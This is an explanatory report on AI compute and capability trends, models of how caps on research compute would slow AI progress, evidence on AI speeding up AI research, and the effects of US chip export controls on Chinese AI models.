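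The nearest equivalent to the cost of a solar panel is the cost of training a model with a fixed level of capability. If each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power, and reaching that capability takes only a third to a quarter as many calculations, the training cost falls by a factor of 4.5 to 6 a year, or about 80%. Solar panel costs typically fall 12% a year, so they take 12 to 14 years to fall by as much.

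The evaluation nonprofit METR measures AI capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from METR's finding that the horizon at 50% success on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which fits the faster pace of recent years.

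| Trend | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | × 1.49 | 21 months |
| Training compute of leading models | × 5 | 5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | × 3 to 4 | 6 to 8 months |
| Cost of training to a fixed capability | ÷ 4.5 to 6 | 5 to 6 months |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | × 3.3 | 7 months |
| Time horizon, recent pace | × 8 | 4 months |

A cost curve tracks the price of a product that stays much the same, while a capability curve tracks the performance of the best product available, whatever it costs. Epoch AI finds that training costs for leading models are rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar gives 5.2, almost exactly the yearly growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, more than three-quarters of that growth comes from companies spending more, and the rest from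 better chips. A policy that made investors more cautious could therefore slow the capability curve without affecting the cost of a fixed capability.

Capability also lacks a natural unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates of how fast time horizons grow seem more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, while a plausible error in the human completion times could shift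 the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### Two causes that rise together

Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and time horizon have all grown at fairly steady percentage rates. Plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, time horizon therefore forms a straight line whether or not compute is the cause, as cost does against cumulative production. At OpenAI, time horizon and total research compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

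Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, and capability depends on the product of the two. If a policy halves the growth rate of compute, capability growth drops by about 28% if algorithms improve over time regardless of compute, and by 50% if they improve only because developers have more compute for experiments. The historical record is consistent with both assumptions about algorithms.

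Some evidence suggests that better algorithms depend on compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes a review of improvements to language models since 2017 and tests on a small model of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale were together equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to a 10- to 50-fold increase, but only in large models. Some methods give no benefit in small models, so a developer without much compute might wrongly reject them after testing.

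The tests measured only how well the small model predicted text, and Josephson's team used the literature to classify the largest advances instead of testing them at several scales. Tom Davidson, a researcher who disagrees, points out that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer groups now do frontier-scale training runs. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which few outsiders can afford.

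### A model in which algorithms depend on experiments

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Write C for training compute, A for algorithmic efficiency and X for the compute a company uses for experiments. Time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency:

time horizon = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. If γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then

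growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The growth of A depends on experiments, and on how many of the easier ideas researchers have already used:

growth of A is proportional to X^λ / A^β

λ measures how much more experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If X grows faster than the difficulty of research, algorithmic progress speeds up until the difficulty catches up. If X grows more slowly, progress slows down. Either way it settles at the rate where X^λ and A^β grow equally fast:

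growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of X

At today's growth rates, half of any adjustment takes a matter of months. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, both grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, so γ, the ratio of the first rate to the second, must also have been constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

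Growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute only if the model leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add OpenAI's staff, which grew 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because human staff grow slowly compared with compute. It could be much larger if AI systems did the research, which the main model assumes they don't.

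### The test on Llama and Qwen

To measure γ, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differ in training compute but not in algorithms. They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained using much the same methods. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally does.

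On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's developers split compute between model size and data. The estimated slope, γ, is about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in training compute multiplies time horizon by about 2.8.

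This is better evidence than the historical trend because it holds algorithms fixed. But it covers only two model families, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. It also tests only half of the theory, since comparing finished models of different sizes can show what training compute does, but not whether less compute for experiments would have slowed the discovery of better algorithms.

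The researchers also used γ to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year. This is in line with the other estimates, but the confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### A forecast of slower growth, and what has happened since

Compute may not keep growing at its recent pace. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Investors therefore wait longer to see the return on each increase. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster that would arrive in 2030 if the trend continued would instead arrive around 2035. Epoch AI adds that the leading companies have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips,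 which can't continue once they hold most of them.

Whitfill and colleagues put OpenAI's spending projections into their model. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The model predicts that AI will reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and one-week tasks at 50% success would come seven years late instead of two.

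Progress since November 2025 has been faster than the old trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. At the old rate, that increase would have taken almost nine months. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that prediction was much too low. The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say capabilities are getting harder to measure.

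The faster pace is hard to explain with this model. If γ is 0.45 and training compute still grows fivefold a year, a four-month doubling requires algorithmic efficiency to rise about 20-fold a year, several times the usual estimates. One possible reason for the faster pace is reinforcement learning, in which an AI system is trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. This has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, and METR's software tasks may reflect those gains more than other abilities. Another possible reason is that AI has begun to speed up research.

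This evidence does not test the forecast of a slowdown, because growth in compute has not slowed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. But the evidence does weaken the forecast of a four-year delay. Starting from 12 hours in early 2026, one-month tasks (167 working hours) are just under four doublings away. AI would reach them in the spring of 2028 at the old pace and in mid-2027 at the recent one, before most of the expected slowdown. Starting from 5.3 hours, the low end of the interval, AI would reach them in early 2029 at the old pace.

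### What a tenfold cut would do

A government might also cut compute suddenly instead of slowing its growth. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built the AI Futures Model to study the arrival of advanced AI. Simulations with the model suggest that cutting a company's research compute by 90% would slow its progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Research compute here means the compute used for experiments, final training runs and the AI systems that help with research.

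The calculation treats training compute as a flow, measured in FLOP per year, that builds up a stock of capability. Multiplying today's algorithmic efficiency by all the training compute a company has ever used would misrepresent the effect of a cut. If the analyst cuts that total tenfold, the company's best model immediately becomes much worse in the calculation, although the company still has the model and can keep improving it. If the analyst keeps the total and only slows its growth, the calculation applies each new algorithm to training runs that ended years ago, although a better algorithm helps only with later computation. This understates the effect of the cut.

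Let K be the stock of capability and T the training compute used per year. Then

yearly increase in K = T × A

growth of K = T × A / K

A tenfold cut in T immediately reduces K's growth rate to a tenth of its previous level. The growth rate then partly recovers, because algorithms keep improving while K rises slowly. If T stays constant after the cut, K eventually grows at the same rate as A.

The long-run slowdown, N, follows from comparing a company that suffers the cut with one whose compute stays at its old level, at the moment when each reaches the same K. The first has a tenth of the training compute and grows N times more slowly. By the second equation, it must have algorithms that are 10/N times as efficient. It has therefore already used up more of the easy ideas, which makes further research (10/N)^β times harder. It also has fewer experiments, which reduces its research effort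 by a factor of 10^λ. Together,

N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β

and solving for N gives

N = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

If ideas get only slightly harder to find, β is close to zero and progress slows only by a factor of 10^λ, the same factor by which research effort falls. If they get harder to find very quickly, better algorithms can't make up for the missing compute, and progress slows by the full factor of ten. The modellers' interviews and surveys of AI researchers suggest that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, which makes λ about 0.4. Progress then slows fivefold if β is 1 and just over sixfold if β is 2.

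The sixfold figure compares a cut in compute with constant compute. Because compute is growing today, the slowdown relative to the current trend would be larger. The simulations also treat training as one continuous run. A company that had to start a new model from scratch would lose more time.

The effect of a limit also depends on when it starts. In one run of the AI Futures Model, stopping all growth in compute at the start of 2027 delays the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delays the automation of coding by only about a year, because AI is already close to it by then.

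### AI that does AI research

Both models make compute the main constraint on research. But if AI systems could do the research themselves, every improvement would add to the research workforce, and progress might speed up without any more chips. According to Forethought, a research organisation, it would keep accelerating only if the returns to software research (λ/β in the notation above) exceed 1. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, which is too close to 1 to tell whether they do. But in that estimate, labour accounts for only two-thirds of research effort and compute for the rest. With compute fixed, the returns fall to about 0.64, and progress would slow down.

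The best evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks in 2026 with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

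The result is uncertain. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the case for a lasting acceleration relies on Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders also can't check the main reasons for the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

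Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Algorithms are only one of two inputs to capability, so if training compute grows as before, algorithmic progress has to be two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments don't increase, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which brings Cotra's estimate of the required productivity gain to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

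*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the assumption that experiments didn't increase. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. If software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, as Tadepalli assumes, a tenfold rise in labour alone speeds up progress 3.5-fold, while a tenfold rise in both speeds it up tenfold. Allowing for the added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Labour and compute have risen together, so their effects are hard to separate, as are those of compute and algorithms.

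AI also remains weak at some parts of research. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, including choosing a research direction, because nobody can quickly check the answer.

AI has probably made Anthropic's research faster, but the company's compute spending was growing fourfold a year at the time, so this is weak evidence about what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Automation could even make compute matter more, because a larger workforce needs more experiments. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress about fivefold if it comes two years before AI automates coding, and sixfold if it comes later. Extra coding labour alone can never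 raise research effort more than 15-fold in the model.

### A cap on research compute

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Larsen and Dean (2026) have since proposed a specific limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and companies could use no more than a set share of their compute for research and development that makes models more capable. They could use the rest to serve customers or do other research, such as safety research. In the paper's example, a company that now uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities would have to move most of that 64% to other uses.

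One government could impose such a cap by itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make related proposals for American rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. They suggest starting at home and then seeking international agreement, and think their proposals, with some changes, are promising for an international regime too. They also expect American limits to slow China, since Chinese companies would have less advanced models and algorithms to copy. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work, and reviews ways for the two countries to check on each other.

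Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research by AI rapidly feeds on itself, by a year. The model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a similar delay if every leading developer complies. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. Because the cap limits a share, research compute then grows again as fast as the company's total, and capability returns to its old growth rate after a fixed delay. The delay is the time the total takes to grow 4.3-fold, which is 10 to 12 months if spending grows three- to fourfold a year and each dollar buys 49% more computing power each year.

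The AI Futures Model's formula implies that a 4.3-fold cut in research compute slows progress about threefold, with a range of roughly 2.2 to 3.7 if the uncertainty is the same as for a tenfold cut. But the slowdown would last only if research compute stayed at the lower level. To delay progress by more than a year, a treaty would have to keep lowering the permitted share, or limit the amount of compute instead.

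A treaty could instead freeze the size of training runs. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a freeze that left experiments alone would cut the growth of time horizon by only about half, because better algorithms would keep raising effective compute. If the treaty also froze experiments, growth would gradually fall toward zero. With β at 1, for instance, algorithmic progress would slow from 3.5-fold a year to about 1.4-fold a year after two years. A limit set in FLOP also allows more capable models as algorithms improve. At 3.5-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth in less than two years.

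A cap on experiments is harder to enforce than a limit on a few enormous training runs, because auditors have to tell capability research from other work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer version of their proposal, would have companies log every job with its chip hours, user, model and data. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures.

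Another option is a deployment lag, under which a company could use only models that are at least a set number of months old for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favours compute caps but recommends combining the two. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a lag last longer.

### Catching up when a limit ends

An AI company that still had its chips could restore its research compute almost at once, whereas a solar industry that lost several years of production could not quickly make up the lost experience. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would leave the chips running for customers, so a company that raised research from 15% back to 64% of its compute could increase its research compute 4.3-fold within weeks.

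In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, training compute would then be back at the level it would have reached without the cap. Algorithms would still be behind, but they would improve faster than before because researchers would have used up fewer of the easy ideas. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that such adjustments are half complete within months, so most of a one-year delay could disappear within another year or two.

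Treating training compute as a flow barely changes this conclusion. If yearly training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, each year's training adds about 17 times as much capability, in units of K, as the year before. About 94% of the stock at any time comes from the most recent year, so a company that returned to its old path would soon replace what it had missed.

Catching up would be slower if the limit had also reduced the number of chips. Companies that expected a long freeze would order fewer chips and data centres, which take years to build. No one has tested any of this, because leading developers have not stopped increasing their compute since the current growth began.

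Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting progress and later resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder, and that a pace governments can adjust is more promising. Larsen and Dean agree that a one-year delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up a more durable international regime. In their example, the share of compute for research that doesn't advance capabilities, including safety research, also rises from 4% to 11%, and the results would remain useful after capabilities caught up.

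## US controls on chip exports to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of compute governance, which acts on AI through the chips and data centres it needs. They can slow Chinese AI only if they leave Chinese firms with fewer or weaker chips, this reduces the computing power the firms can use, and less computing power leads to weaker models. The evidence is good for the first step and weaker for each later step.

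### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rules covered chips above certain processing and connection speeds, and the machines for making them. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 the government changed the thresholds to cover the H800, and Nvidia then released the much weaker H20.

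The US government repeatedly changed course in 2025. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again in July, and late in the year approved sales of the H200, a far stronger chip. But Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that Nvidia had sold no H200s there by April 2026, because Beijing had told firms not to buy them. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that in November Beijing was still holding back a shipment of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China.

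Until November 2026, Chinese firms could legally use data centres in other countries to rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule restricting this on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on.

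### Chips: Huawei, memory and smuggling

Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as China's leading ones, which Huawei makes, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, according to testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Huawei's recent Ascend 950PR still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. China also makes few AI chips. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, mostly H800s and H20s, according to Epoch AI.

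Restrictions on chipmaking tools help explain both problems. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes the 950PR without them. Tom's Hardware places SMIC's process for the chip in the 7-nanometre class, which the leading manufacturers reached in about 2018. Since 2022, the United States has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict other tools, as the American Action Forum describes. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues.

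Memory is an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identified HBM as Huawei's main bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 200 times. Epoch AI expects these ratios to be 11 and 9 by 2028, a gap of about 100 times. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would therefore produce at most about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times China's entire HBM supply in 2028, it would reach about 11%.

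Many restricted Nvidia chips still reach China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the cases in indictments and press investigations and found chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer, more powerful chips. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China, mainly because China records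 where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product. A server made in Taiwan that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

The mismatch shows that many servers take an indirect route, which is legal for ordinary servers. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. Their 1.5-gigawatt total also relies on private sources, so outsiders can't check it.

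### Computing power: how much of the gap comes from the controls

China has about 15% of the world's AI chips and the United States about 75%, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. Its forecasters expect these shares to hold through 2027, even with smuggling at current levels and growing domestic production.

The closest thing to a counterfactual is their tentative estimate that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. Chinese companies also spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. If the same money buys 1.6 times as much computing power in the US as in China, these figures imply that American companies acquired 6.4 times as much (4 × 1.6). With the same budgets and no controls, they would still have acquired four times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the controls therefore account for about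 a quarter of the gap.

The controls' true share could well be larger, because companies would probably spend more on chips if they could get good ones legally and quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing blocked the H200, so sales would have been limited even with full American permission.

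### How CAISI measures the lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026). This is the most cited estimate of how far Chinese models trail.

CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

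chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

If a model's capability equals the task's difficulty, it succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, weighting five domains equally: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI finds when the best American model was at DeepSeek's level. The nearest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

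DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. They differ from CAISI's results mainly because the two used different tests. On public mathematics and science benchmarks, CAISI also found V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But V4 Pro solved 46% of a private set of abstract puzzles, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test of translating software into other programming languages, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. CAISI believes V4 Pro does better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

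A commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a Hacker News discussion, reads the results less charitably, as showing that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run. The suspicion is understandable because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and private tests are the best protection against models that have trained on the answers. An independent body with its own private tests could settle the matter.

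CAISI's evaluations also have technical weaknesses. Models now score above 90% on all three of its mathematics benchmarks, so these show little about differences between the best models. Scores also depend on small choices in the test setup. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends.

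### Other estimates and later models

Epoch AI combines benchmarks in a similar way but also estimates how well each one separates strong models from weak ones. By its measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap seems to have been smaller for most of 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December on CAISI's tests.

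In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the frontier on some measures. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for those models.

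In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag of Chinese models in several ways. The usual, backward-looking lag is the time since the US frontier was at the Chinese models' current level. The forward-looking lag is the time Chinese models will take to reach today's US frontier. If the frontier is speeding up, the forward-looking lag is longer.

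| Chinese model or group | Basis of the estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| All leading models since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01's calculation with Epoch AI's method | 4.4 to 5.3 |
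| Chinese trend in July 2026 | Time to reach the best American model of April 2026 | 11 (forward-looking) |

The Artificial Analysis index gives the smallest lag partly because agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese firms are strong at, make up 58% of it. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

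Some analysts give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The Stanford AI Index had put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because capability has no natural zero. On a scale like CAISI's, adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap without changing the models.

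All these measures compare only models that developers let outsiders test. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the company that makes GLM-5.2, has warned that the gap may be widening because American firms have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The difference in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Time horizon doubled just over once in eight months at the pace of 2019 to 2025, but doubles twice in that time at the recent pace.

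### Did the controls cause the lag?

We can't compare China with an otherwise identical country that could buy any chip it wanted. We also can't learn much from changes in China's AI lag, because Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first controls. The controls also tightened and loosened while Chinese firms were investing more, smugglers were getting better organised and American firms were releasing reasoning models. A stable lag could mean that the controls did nothing or that they stopped China from catching up.

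The compute estimates allow a rough calculation. If Chinese firms know the same methods as American ones and lack only chips, they trail by the time it takes effective compute at the frontier, which grows about 17.5-fold a year (5 for training compute × 3.5 for algorithms), to cover the gap:

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(17.5)

If their methods are out of date by the same number of months as their models, 5 replaces 17.5 and the lag is longer.

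| Compute gap | Lag with the same methods | Lag with older methods |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 times, the gap in 2025 purchases | 8 months | 14 months |
| 4 times, the same gap without controls | 6 months | 10 months |
| Difference due to the controls | 2 months | 3.5 months |

By this calculation, the controls had delayed Chinese AI by two to three and a half months, and Chinese firms would have trailed by at least six months anyway because they spent less. Brookings likewise attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese start-ups to limited capital as well as export controls. The calculation uses national totals, but the best model depends on how much computing power a single developer can assemble. It also assumes that the controls did not affect the spending gap, so it probably understates their effect.

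The measured lag of about seven months is at the short end of what the compute gap implies, which suggests that Chinese firms learn American methods quickly. One way they learn is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic claims that Chinese firms have stayed close through loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with these firms and campaigns for stricter controls, but it has some evidence. In September 2026, it said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models and linked them to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

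DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated in October that their firm was three to six months behind and that losing all access to distillation would increase the gap to nine months (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). By that estimate, distillation shortens the gap by three to six months, which is at least as long as the delay from the controls calculated above. The estimate is second-hand, but the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on American models.

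### The squeeze of November 2026

The remote-access rule should affect Chinese firms more than earlier rules did. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres abroad supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Losing all of it would widen the compute gap by a factor of 1.4, equivalent to another one and a half to three months by the same calculation. The future loss is larger, because the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had expected this overseas supply to nearly triple during 2027.

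The Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if the United States also stopped smuggling and withdrew its licences for the H200, the American lead in computing power in 2027 would double, from 6 times to 12 times. By the calculation above, a doubling adds three to five months to the lag. The estimate assumes very good enforcement, and the rule still leaves gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

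Chinese AI firms already show signs of disruption. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centres. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Z.ai had planned to release its largest model, GLM-5.5, in November but may now release it in the first quarter of 2027 or later. These reports are consistent with a wider gap in 2027, but firms that miss deadlines also have an incentive to blame American policy.

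Even if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, and those defences had already delayed GLM-5.5 before the new rule took effect. Comparing Chinese firms might help separate the two effects. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu own large data centres in China, whereas start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax depend more on rented chips. If the start-ups fall behind the large firms during 2027, even though both groups have lost access to distillation, the remote-access rule is the more likely cause.

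### Did scarcity make Chinese firms more efficient?

Critics of the controls argue that they forced Chinese firms to use computing power more efficiently. The standard example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips and reported that the final training run cost under $6 million. The H800's slow connections had made communication between chips a bottleneck, so DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage it. Because the 2022 rules directly caused that slowness, they probably contributed to at least this improvement.

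DeepSeek's models remain cheap for what they can do. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar capability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. But some Chinese models are expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes nearly an hour per task on the office-work test, and costs more to run there than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which it outperforms.

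It is also unclear how much the controls pushed Chinese firms to use chips more efficiently. Any firm with a quarter of its rivals' budget has good reason to save on chips, and American firms were improving their algorithms several-fold a year without a legal limit on their chip supply. Scarcity may even slow the search for better methods by leaving fewer chips for experiments.

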